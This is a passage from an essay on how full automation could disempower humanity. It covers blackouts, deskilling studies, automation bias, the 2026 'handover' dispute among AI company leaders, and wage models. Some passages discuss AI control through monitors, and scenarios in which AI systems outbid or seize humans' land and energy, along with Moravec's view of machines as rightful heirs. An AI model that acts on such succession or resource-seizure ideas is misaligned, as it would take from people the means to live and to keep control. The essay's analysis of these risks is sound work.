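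Power failures can affect more people. In July 2012 a blackout covered parts of India where some 600 million people lived, and engineers restored most of the supply within about a day. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. Engineers had the Spanish transmission network running again by about four the next morning, using power from France and Morocco and hydroelectric stations that can start without an outside supply.

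A much longer failure followed Hurricane Maria, which destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017. Reconnecting nearly everyone took about eleven months. The official death toll is 2,975 in a population of about 3.3 million, or roughly one person in 1,100. That figure covers the whole disaster, not just the loss of power, and ships and aircraft also brought in fuel, food and generators.

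These cases were either very widespread but short, or long but local, and in the longest one help came from places that still had power. In a worldwide failure lasting years, there would be no such places to help, so ordinary blackouts give only weak evidence about it and researchers have to use models instead.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) modelled how harvests would change if the world lost its electrical infrastructure, for example through a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a pandemic or a cyberattack. Without electricity, industry could not keep producing the fuel, fertiliser and pesticides that modern farms use. In the model, yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat fell less in the first year, while farmers could ration the remaining stocks of these supplies, and by roughly a third to a half once the stocks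 ran out.

A loss on that scale would probably cause the worst famine in history, though at least half the harvest would remain. People could eat some of the grain that now goes to animals, and farmers who use little diesel or fertiliser today would lose less of their crop. But without fuel, lorries could not take food to distant cities, so deaths could far exceed what the fall in yields alone would cause.

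In the opposite case, industry survives a disaster that stops all outdoor crops. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could then make enough food in other ways, without imports, before its stores ran out. Large reserves would give the country time, and its varied industry might keep most factories running without trade. The reasoning applies less well to a small country that imports most of its food and machinery.

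Together, the two studies suggest that people could survive for a while on either farming or industry if they lost the other. A work-free economy might lose both at once, because the same kind of machine would run farms and factories. It would also have few farmers. In Moersdorf and colleagues' scenario, farms run short of supplies, but some people still know when to plant wheat. After a century of automated farming, people might have to learn that from books during a food shortage.

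### From collapse to extinction

The world has a little over 8 billion people. A collapse that killed 99.9 per cent of 8 billion would leave

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000.

A catastrophe can kill nearly everyone and still be a long way from causing extinction. A death rate of 99.9 per cent would leave eight million people, slightly fewer than live in Switzerland. By common estimates, that is about as many people as were alive when farming began some 12,000 years ago, or rather more. A death rate of 99.99 per cent would leave 800,000 people, and one of 99.9999 per cent would leave 8,000.

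Recovery would be slow, but not necessarily unlikely. If 8 million survivors increased by 1 per cent a year, the population would return to 8 billion in about 700 years. At a tenth of that rate, which is closer to population growth before modern medicine, it would take almost 7,000 years. Much smaller groups have founded lasting societies. Perhaps a few hundred Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around 1300, and about 100,000 of their descendants lived there when James Cook arrived in 1769.

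Those settlers knew how to fish, garden and build boats, and they could rely on one another. Eight million people scattered in cities that no longer worked, without tools or seed, would be much worse off. Most might die in the second or third year. But humanity would die out only if every group did, including herders in Mongolia, fishing villages in Indonesia and farmers in the Andes who had never depended much on the system.

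Something would therefore have to keep preventing recovery after the first disaster. It could be a lasting change in the environment, such as poisoned air or a climate in which crops failed everywhere, or a series of pandemics that reached even remote groups. Machines might also prevent recovery if they stopped supplying people but kept running for some other purpose, occupying the farmland and using the water. That would be a strange kind of breakdown, since the machines would stop feeding people but still do nearly everything else, and it is closer to the fear that machines will outbid people for resources. A more complete breakdown would leave more land and scrap metal for the survivors.

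The last possibility is that everyone would come to live within the system, leaving no herders or fishing villages by the time it failed. For that to happen, a society would have to spread its comforts to everyone on Earth and persuade everyone to accept them. This is possible, but it would take a long time, and a single community that refused would be enough to prevent it.

Survivors might also live on without ever rebuilding an advanced civilisation. Earlier generations have already dug up much of the coal, oil and ore that lay near the surface. Survivors could salvage refined steel and copper from ruined cities, but they would find little coal there. A permanent failure to recover would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition even if people survived for a million years. The risk of such a failure would lower Q in the formula from Sienicki and Sienicki, where Q is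 the chance that a civilisation-scale catastrophe does not lead to an existential one. Nobody has a good way to measure Q, since no industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide.

### Spares, manual skills and institutions

Engineers have long guarded against common-mode failure by avoiding having only one of anything. A country can keep several suppliers, run different software on its backup systems and divide its grid into parts that can work alone. Spain and Portugal recovered within a day partly because their neighbours' grids had not gone down. But spares cost money every year and are needed perhaps once in a generation, so a firm that drops them looks more efficient until it needs them. Regulators can force all firms to keep them, as they already do with banks' reserves and aircraft engines.

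Manual fallbacks work on the same principle. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015 because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation. A fallback of this kind needs people who practise it, so this reply depends on how fast skills fade and how much work it takes to maintain them.

Within weeks of Joy's essay, John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid gave a broader reply in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying he saw the technology rushing forward but not the governments, courts, protest movements and markets that routinely redirect technologies. They also teased futurists for counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the rest easy.

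Brown and Duguid's best example is nuclear power. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), the longer version of their reply, they write that as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century. There turned out to be about 100, which they attribute to politics, protest and regulation as well as technical trouble. They tell a similar story about genetically modified crops. Aventis earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up in the food supply.

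Kaczynski's argument is open to the same criticism. He moves from people delegating some decisions to people delegating nearly all of them, without considering the part that parliaments, trade unions and lawsuits might play. Brown and Duguid add that warning of a disaster can help prevent it. They think that Malthus, who predicted that population would outrun food, and other prophets of disaster helped prevent the futures they feared in this way.

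Their reply has two weaknesses. First, they doubted that machines were a serious threat partly because robots could not learn in any significant way and had less common sense than a five-year-old. AI systems have since learned to write software and prove theorems, so that reason no longer holds. Second, their examples show people rejecting technologies that they could still do without. In 1974, for instance, nobody depended on the nuclear plants because they had not yet been built. People would find it harder to boycott a system that grows all their food, and harder still if they had no jobs from which to strike. Britain did give up coal while relying on it, but it had other power stations to turn to and twelve years to make the change.

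Brown and Duguid are probably right about the years before full automation, when people still have plenty of ways to slow things down. Their reply is much less convincing about what people could do afterwards.

### Handing over on purpose

Kaczynski did not suggest that people would hand power to machines deliberately, but in November 2026 some of the people who run AI companies argued in public about whether anyone was planning to. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article on the news site Axios, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of the view compare it to self-driving cars. They think that once the machine is clearly safer, insisting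 on a human driver becomes irrational or even unethical.

Mills also cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a New York Times interview that February, Amodei had said that people would want AI to take over decisions that affect lives and safety. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems give people resources for whatever the systems think is worth rewarding, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

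Rivals objected to the whole idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called losing all agency, control and voice in the future "a terrible sales pitch", even in exchange for a cure for cancer.

On the day Axios published its report, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions. He argued that even if they were right, efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios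 reporting on AI and free will*). Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its story.

The evidence about Amodei's position is fairly good, because he has written about it at length. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reprinted the reply in full and found that it matched Amodei's other public statements. The claim about Anthropic's staff is harder to check. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher there, has publicly disowned the idea of a handover, so the view is not universal there.

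Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposes the first and wants much of the second, with exceptions. He does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, and he would slow some uses that destroy jobs too quickly. The distinction is reasonable, but Kaczynski argues that people can lose control of the government without handing it over, because they have handed over so many tasks.

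Mowshowitz doubts that any AI company has a stable way to keep control of AI. He knows of only one alternative that is not at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI at all. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful that people can keep control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He concedes that this would fail on the present path. It would also make people depend on the monitors.

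A parliament that sets the speed limit for self-driving cars still governs them. Suppose it later asks an AI system what the limit should be, employs nobody who can check the answer, and could not take the cars off the road without causing shortages in the shops. Its members would then be close to the position Kaczynski described, without ever having voted to give up control.

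## Losing the skills to do without the machines

Enfeeblement, the loss of skill through disuse, could leave a parliament unable to check its AI system's advice, even if it employed people who could do so twenty years earlier. It makes dependence harder to escape, because manual fallbacks and gradual replacements work only if somebody still knows how to run them.

Skills can disappear in three ways. Experienced people get rusty once a machine does the task. Newcomers never learn, because the machine does the simple jobs beginners used to practise on. And people who still have the skill may stop applying it and accept the machine's answer even when it is wrong. In a hospital, an experienced radiologist might get worse at spotting tumours, a trainee might never learn to spot them, and a colleague who still can might sign a software report that misses one.

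The computer scientist Stuart Russell did much to bring the idea of enfeeblement into the debate about AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he treats it as a problem that would remain even if engineers learned to build machines that reliably serve people. He argues that civilisation has lasted because each generation taught the next, which has taken about a trillion person-years of learning. If machines hold all the knowledge, it may seem pointless for any one person to spend years acquiring it, but if everyone reasons that way, humanity loses its autonomy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, included enfeeblement in a 2022 list of eight speculative hazards, citing *WALL-E*. In a longer survey of catastrophic risks a year later, he and his co-authors linked it to competition, which pushes firms to automate even if they dislike the consequences.

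### Experts who get out of practice

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but they used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent of the later ones (145 of 648).

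Lost skill may not explain the whole drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients off their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. The doctors were busier, and their new patients may have had fewer adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding one were still 31 per cent lower, but other differences could remain. With the software, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below their old rate without it. Either their skill had fallen too far for the software to make up for it, or the patients or the workload had changed.

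*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear evidence of such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before that period and 27.2 per cent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while they had the software and no less often once it was gone.

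The Norwegian data cannot rule out a modest loss, since for the experienced doctors they are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. But they make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely, as far as the two measures are comparable. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. If the Polish doctors had only become less attentive, they might recover within weeks of losing the software. Their inattention would be bad for patients in the meantime, but it would be a much milder problem than forgetting how to do the job.

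### Beginners who never learn

Experts at least have a skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who were still learning. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The point scores in the paper imply a gap nearer 15 percentage points. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. The assisted group also did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

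The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four who let it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65. These groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the second group may already have been keener to learn.

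People can also fail to understand work they have just produced. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly, and the rest used a chatbot that offered only short generic examples. The students with the agent built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When they had to add features without the agent, their better starting code gave them little advantage, but they still preferred the agent.

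Small experiments tend to overestimate effects, and a larger one found a smaller effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 585 people who solved 11 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then three more unaided. Those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the last three, against 77 per cent for the rest, a gap of 0.19 standard deviations. The paper's first experiment had found a gap of 16 points, but it excluded people who got too many early problems wrong. Weak solvers with an AI assistant could avoid exclusion by asking it for the answers, which could have widened the gap. To prevent this, the second experiment, which produced the smaller gap, tested everyone beforehand.

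These sessions lasted from 15 minutes to a little over an hour. A chess study ran for three months, with more than 200 students who all received automatic tips from an AI tutor. Half could also ask for the best move whenever they liked. Those students improved by 30 per cent and the others by 64 per cent, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, and the gap was still there weeks later. The students who could ask for moves did so sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking every three or four turns, though several knew it was bad for their chess. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether either kind of help is better than ordinary practice.

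### Machines that teach

AI can also build skills. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classes built lessons around an AI tutor for eight weeks. Their pupils gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The margin of error runs from almost nothing (0.03) to 0.49. Pupils who were already strong gained most. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the exams.

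Results elsewhere differ. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report on two years of remedial mathematics sessions in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils used Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor. Pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the exercises achieve without AI, perhaps because pupils seldom used the tutor. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes another randomised trial, in which teachers rather than pupils got an AI assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and the students of teachers who were already weak also scored lower on final exams. Yet *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly by supervised pen-and-paper exams.

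The way the help was designed probably explains some of this. The tutor in Sierra Leone gave a direct solution in only 2 per cent of its messages, and a teacher had planned the lesson, whereas the programmers could get a finished answer by asking. But restricting help does not always improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested 334 university students preparing for an exam that carried rewards for good results. An AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found a hint of the same in medicine. They compared only six doctors, and those who had trained with AI later performed better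 than those who had trained without it.

So AI does not inevitably make beginners worse, but somebody has to want them to learn, which is a problem for a work-free economy. Schools design tutors that withhold answers because pupils will need the knowledge, and employers put up with slow trainees because they will need experts later. The employers' motive may already be weakening. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data showing that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since late 2022, while the same firms took on more older ones. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, may have contributed. But a firm that hires no juniors relies on other firms to train its future seniors, and if every firm stops hiring juniors, there will eventually be no new seniors to hire.

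### Accepting the wrong answer

Psychologists call the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgement automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, the German radiologist Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure dropped from 80 per cent to 20.

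These radiologists knew enough to overrule the machine but often did not. The experiment was far too short for them to have lost their skill. Deferring to the software is the quickest route to enfeeblement, because it can begin the day the software arrives. It also deprives people of practice, so their skills decay faster.

People check a machine's work less as they come to trust it. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant to them as they trust AI-written code more. This may be reasonable. If a program has one mistake in ten thousand lines, a person who reads every line will spend most of the time finding nothing wrong, and will probably not be paying attention when the mistake appears. As machines become more reliable, human checking therefore becomes less worthwhile and less effective.

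### What a few months can show

All these studies are short compared with the process Russell describes. Nobody expects the Polish doctors' adenoma detection rate to keep falling by six points every three months, which would bring it to zero within another year. The loss might level off, reverse, or continue slowly for decades. If medical schools stopped training surgeons tomorrow, the youngest would still be operating about thirty-five years from now, so a three-year trial could miss the decline altogether.

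Each study also measures a single skill. A programmer who remembers less about one code library may have used the time she saved to learn something else, which a quiz about the library would not detect. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data are not enough to determine whether AI erodes skill formation across a whole population. Companies' records of AI use don't show what people could do without it, and experiments test independent ability only in narrow groups.

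The people in the studies also still work or expect to. A junior developer interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) feared never becoming as good as programmers who grew up without AI, and that fear is a reason to practise. A work-free economy would remove the wage that rewards practice, and none of these trials reproduces that condition. They support the claim that people learn less when a machine gives them the answers, but they give little indication of how far a society would let its skills decline.

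### Does it matter if nobody needs the skill?

Most adults in rich countries cannot ride a horse, and many use a phone to divide a restaurant bill, but few are worse off for it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which an Egyptian king warns that writing will make people forgetful. The king may have been right about memory, but people gained far more from writing than they lost. On this view, what is called enfeeblement is really specialisation. A surgeon who no longer has to sharpen her own instruments has more time for surgery, and under full automation people would have more time for whatever they enjoy.

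Losing a skill matters little if people needed it only to produce something that machines now make or do for them. Cars replaced horses, for example, and drivers whose cars break down call a mechanic instead of going back to riding. Losing the skills to check, repair and govern the machines matters more, because people need those skills most when the machines go wrong. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to take over in an emergency, so the operator gets little practice and then faces the hardest cases.

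Air France flight 447 is the standard example. In June 2009 ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The engines were working, and the sensors had recovered within about a minute. The pilots had flown for thousands of hours, but they had spent almost none of that time flying by hand at high altitude.

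Flying has nevertheless become much safer since airlines automated it, which counts seriously against the fear. A society could lose some skill, suffer an occasional disaster because of it, and still be better off. Airlines also responded by training pilots in simulators to recover from such upsets. They could do this because regulators investigated the crash and required the training, which cost little compared with running an airline. Keeping a few thousand people able to run water systems or audit AI software might be similarly affordable, particularly in a very rich economy.

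Training would not solve everything. Shen and Tamkin worry that people with weaker coding skills will find it harder to supervise increasingly capable AI systems, which is plausible while human experts can still follow the work. But once machines design things that even the most skilled humans could never have understood, practice will not enable people to check them, just as a village doctor from 1900, however skilled, could not check a modern gene therapy. The problem then is that machines have surpassed human skill, rather than that human skill has declined. People would need machines that can explain their designs or check one another, and some grounds for trusting the result.

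### From individuals to the species

The whole species would be enfeebled only if every group lost the same skills and could not recover them. Tasmania may be a small-scale precedent. Rising seas cut it off from Australia some 10,000 or more years ago, and archaeologists have found that its people later stopped making bone tools and eating most fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that a population of a few thousand had too few good teachers to keep difficult crafts going. Other researchers dispute this and think the Tasmanians dropped what they no longer needed. Either way, they lived on the island successfully until British colonists arrived. Today there are billions of people, and they can write down what they know.

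Written records are of limited help because much of a skill never gets written down. In the 2000s the United States wanted to refurbish nuclear warheads that contained a secret material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and most of the staff who knew had retired or left. When engineers rebuilt the process, the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the original recipe had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The first makers had not known about the impurity, and modern purification removed it. The programme lost at least a year and tens of millions of dollars. The engineers succeeded with the help of old samples and a great deal of general expertise. A society that had lost that expertise too would have had a much harder time.

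Hobbyists would preserve some of these skills. People still play chess, though computers have beaten the world's best players since 1997, and others forge knives or restore steam engines for pleasure. If one person in ten thousand kept up a given craft, a world of 8 billion would have 800,000 practitioners. But people choose hobbies for fun, so many more would bake bread than maintain a sewage works, and nobody can run a chip factory as a hobby. Societies can also keep a craft alive on purpose. The shrine at Ise in Japan is traditionally rebuilt every twenty years, which gives each generation of carpenters a chance to learn from the last.

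Groups that refuse the technology are better insurance against extinction. About 400,000 Amish people live in North America, many of them on farms that use horses, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years. A general collapse would hurt them too, because they buy steel, medicine and much else from their neighbours, but they would still know how to farm with horses.

Enfeeblement could take away humanity's control much more easily than it could cause extinction. Humanity would lose control if the officials, judges and voters of the main powers could no longer tell whether their machines were governing well, even if millions of other people could still farm and build. An Amish farmer could still feed his family if an AI system that managed the currency failed, but he could not have warned the central bank that the system was about to fail.

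## Being priced out of land, energy and food

The Amish farmer could go on feeding his family only if he kept his land. Farmland in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, which has one of the largest Amish settlements, has become so expensive that many families there have taken up carpentry or moved to cheaper states. The carpenters get by because other Americans buy their furniture. Under full automation, machines would make furniture for less, and firms might bid against Amish families for land to use for solar panels and computers. Ordinary land sales could then leave people without the means to live, even if nothing broke down and people still knew how to farm.

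### Robots as the higher bidders

Hans Moravec, who helped to found the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, put this fear most starkly in his book *Robot* (1998). Joy quoted the passage in the same essay as Kaczynski's. Moravec begins with biology. Species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors, he writes, and his example is South America, where nearly all the marsupials vanished within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in placental mammals from the north. He thinks superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market:

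1. Robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space.
2. Their bidding drives the prices of all three "beyond human reach".
3. People cannot afford the necessities of life, and they die out.

Moravec writes that the industries would price people out "incidentally" as they bid against each other. This would not require any intent to harm people.

Moravec's biological example is weaker than it sounds. Palaeontologists think the exchange of animals went on for millions of years, not the few thousand he allowed for the marsupials' defeat, and several of the southern predators seem to have died out before northern cats and dogs arrived in any number. Opossums spread north and now live as far away as Canada. But the economic argument doesn't depend on this example, which didn't involve a market.

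Moravec also qualified the argument. No real market is completely free, because governments collect taxes. He thought they could use the revenue to support people "in high style" on what the robots produced, perhaps for a long while.

Five years earlier, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) described another way people could run out of money. Moravec imagined robots running the farms and factories while almost all people worked at amusing each other. Today a singer can buy bread because bakers and farm workers buy concert tickets. Robots would not buy tickets, so the money the singer spent on bread would stay with the bakery instead of returning to her. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could pay for.

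Moravec saw that this left out the shareholders, who would still collect the bakery's profits and could buy tickets even if no human worked there. The result would resemble a feudal society with robots in place of serfs, where everyone without capital made a living by serving the people who had it. Moravec doubted that voters would accept that. He mentioned a proposal from the early 1980s by James Albus, an American government automation expert, to give all citizens stock in trusts that owned automated industries, a form of universal basic capital. His own suggestion was to tax robot companies and pay out the money as a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth".

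The 1993 problem would be much easier to solve than the 1998 one. When food is piling up in warehouses, a small payment to everyone is enough to clear it. In the 1998 problem, food is scarce because robot firms want the fields, so people would have to use their payments to bid against those firms. The two problems differ in whether machines are customers as well as producers. A summary of Korinek's talk *The economics of transformative AI* suggests they could be, since an economy could run perfectly well "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". The parable of the hammer factory left open who would buy the hammers, and in Moravec's later version the buyers are other factories.

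### Heirs or usurpers

None of this made Moravec unhappy. In the 1993 essay, people who stay on Earth enjoy a long, comfortable retirement, while those who want to turn themselves into powerful machines have to leave for space. There they live among former companies that no longer answer to human voters. Anyone who falls behind is likely to be "eaten", meaning a neighbour takes over their space, materials and energy. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed on Earth too long before changing.

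He could write this calmly because he regarded the machines as our descendants. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a short account of his book, quotes him as saying they would grow from us, share our goals and values, and be the "children of our minds". On this view, human extinction would be no sadder than a grandmother dying while her grandchildren thrive.

The comparison leaves out how the inheritance would happen. Grandchildren do not usually take their grandmother's house and food while she still needs them. If rising prices killed people who wanted to live, that would be a calamity for them, whatever came afterwards. A gradual and voluntary change would be different. Joy quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said he was fond of his body but would accept a silicon one if it let him live to 200. Joy doubted that anything human would survive such a transfer, and thought the robots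 would in no sense be our children.

If the heirs had no experiences, a solar system full of busy factories would contain nobody to benefit from them. Moravec confidently predicts that they would share human values, but this fits awkwardly with his own account of space, where Darwinian selection decides which machines last. His reason for hope is that beings who live for ever have to protect their reputations, so they would benefit from being decent. That might keep them honest with one another, but it gives them little reason to be decent to humans, who would have almost nothing to trade.

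Part of this dispute is about how to define existential risk. Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include machines. If an existential catastrophe is defined as human extinction, Moravec's future counts as one, however good the machines that replace humans turn out to be.

### When human work stops being essential

Moravec had no model of wages or prices, but economists have since built several. The first thing they need to settle is when an economy stops needing people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe production with two equations:

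Y = F(K, S)

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Output Y comes from physical capital K, which includes computers and robots, and from the thinking S that directs it. Humans supply some of this thinking (H) and machines the rest (AI), and β sets the weight of each. The important number is ω, which describes how easily one kind of thinking can replace the other. Production needs both kinds if ω is negative, but can do without people if ω is between 0 and 1.

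In an invented example, β is one half, human thinking stays fixed at 1, and machine thinking grows from 1 to 99. With ω at −1, total thinking rises only from 1 to 1.98, and it can never pass 2 however much AI anyone adds. Human thinking limits the total, so people earn 99 per cent of everything the economy pays for thinking. With ω at 1, total thinking rises from 1 to 50 and people earn 1 per cent. If everyone then stopped work, production in the first economy would cease, while the second would lose only 1 per cent of its thinking.

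The same abundance of cheap AI can therefore make human workers very well paid or nearly irrelevant. Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which machines do some essential tasks alone but others still need people. Workers move into the tasks that need them, and their share of income settles well above zero in the long run. Once machines can do every essential task, the labour share, measured here as pay for human thinking, tends towards zero. So does the share that goes to AI software, because anyone can copy it onto whatever hardware exists. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of physical capital.

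Those owners are a fairly small group. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

They also describe something close to Moravec's competition. AI systems might come to manage and reinvest their own earnings, with everyone respecting human property at first. The human economy would continue beside a much faster one until it was a tiny part of the whole, and the two might then come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. It would be an AI takeover if the machines seized these resources, but in Moravec's version they buy them at the market price.

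Growiec and colleagues use equations to show what follows if ω becomes positive, but they do not try to estimate whether or when that will happen.

### How far wages would fall

Wages could drop before machines can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates four futures, treating work as many small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can.

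| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise for ever, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some hard ones remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

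Two processes have opposite effects on wages in these simulations. Automation pushes workers into the tasks that machines cannot yet do, which lowers their pay. Investment supplies more machines for the automated tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages fall when automation outpaces investment, and they recover in the last scenario because investment catches up while some tasks still need people.

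"Collapse" here means that the wage falls until a worker earns only what an equally productive piece of capital earns. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage drops by nearly two-thirds, so somebody on $60,000 a year would end up with about $21,000. That drop would ruin many households, but the new wage would still be far above subsistence. For workers to starve, the model would have to include something that investment cannot produce more of.

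Korinek and Suh also add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that takes a tenth of all income. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about ten years, and after about 25 years workers are no longer scarcer than machines, although some tasks always remain that only people can do. In another version, AI also speeds up research, and wages rise along with everything else. They expect both forces to operate but do not model them together, so the simulations do not show which would be stronger.

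### Why there would be jobs, and why they might not feed anyone

Many economists answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that people gain from specialising and trading even with someone who is better at everything. Suppose a lawyer earns $200 an hour and types twice as fast as her secretary. An hour of his typing saves her half an hour, worth $100, so she gains by hiring him at any wage below $100 an hour. He can therefore earn a good living even though he is worse at both jobs.

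The secretary does well because the lawyer's time is scarce. Now suppose that a machine can do both the legal work and the typing, and that anyone can rent another copy of it for 50 cents an hour. If it types twice as fast as the secretary, an hour of his work saves half an hour of rental, or 25 cents. Comparative advantage still holds, and he can still find a job, but nobody will pay him more than 25 cents an hour. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, that comparative advantage is compatible with a wage too low to buy enough calories to live on.

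Suppose more generously that the machine only matches him. He can then earn at most 50 cents an hour, and a full-time year of 2,000 hours brings in

2,000 × $0.50 = $1,000.

The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3 a day, or $1,095 a year. He would fall below it while working full time, even with no children to support.

The price of 50 cents is invented, but the price of machine thinking is certainly falling. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 each year. At that rate, a machine that cost 50 cents an hour would cost about 4 cents a year later. The measurements cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a robot plumber. The same page estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million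 copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient ones, compared with a human workforce of more than 3.5 billion today.

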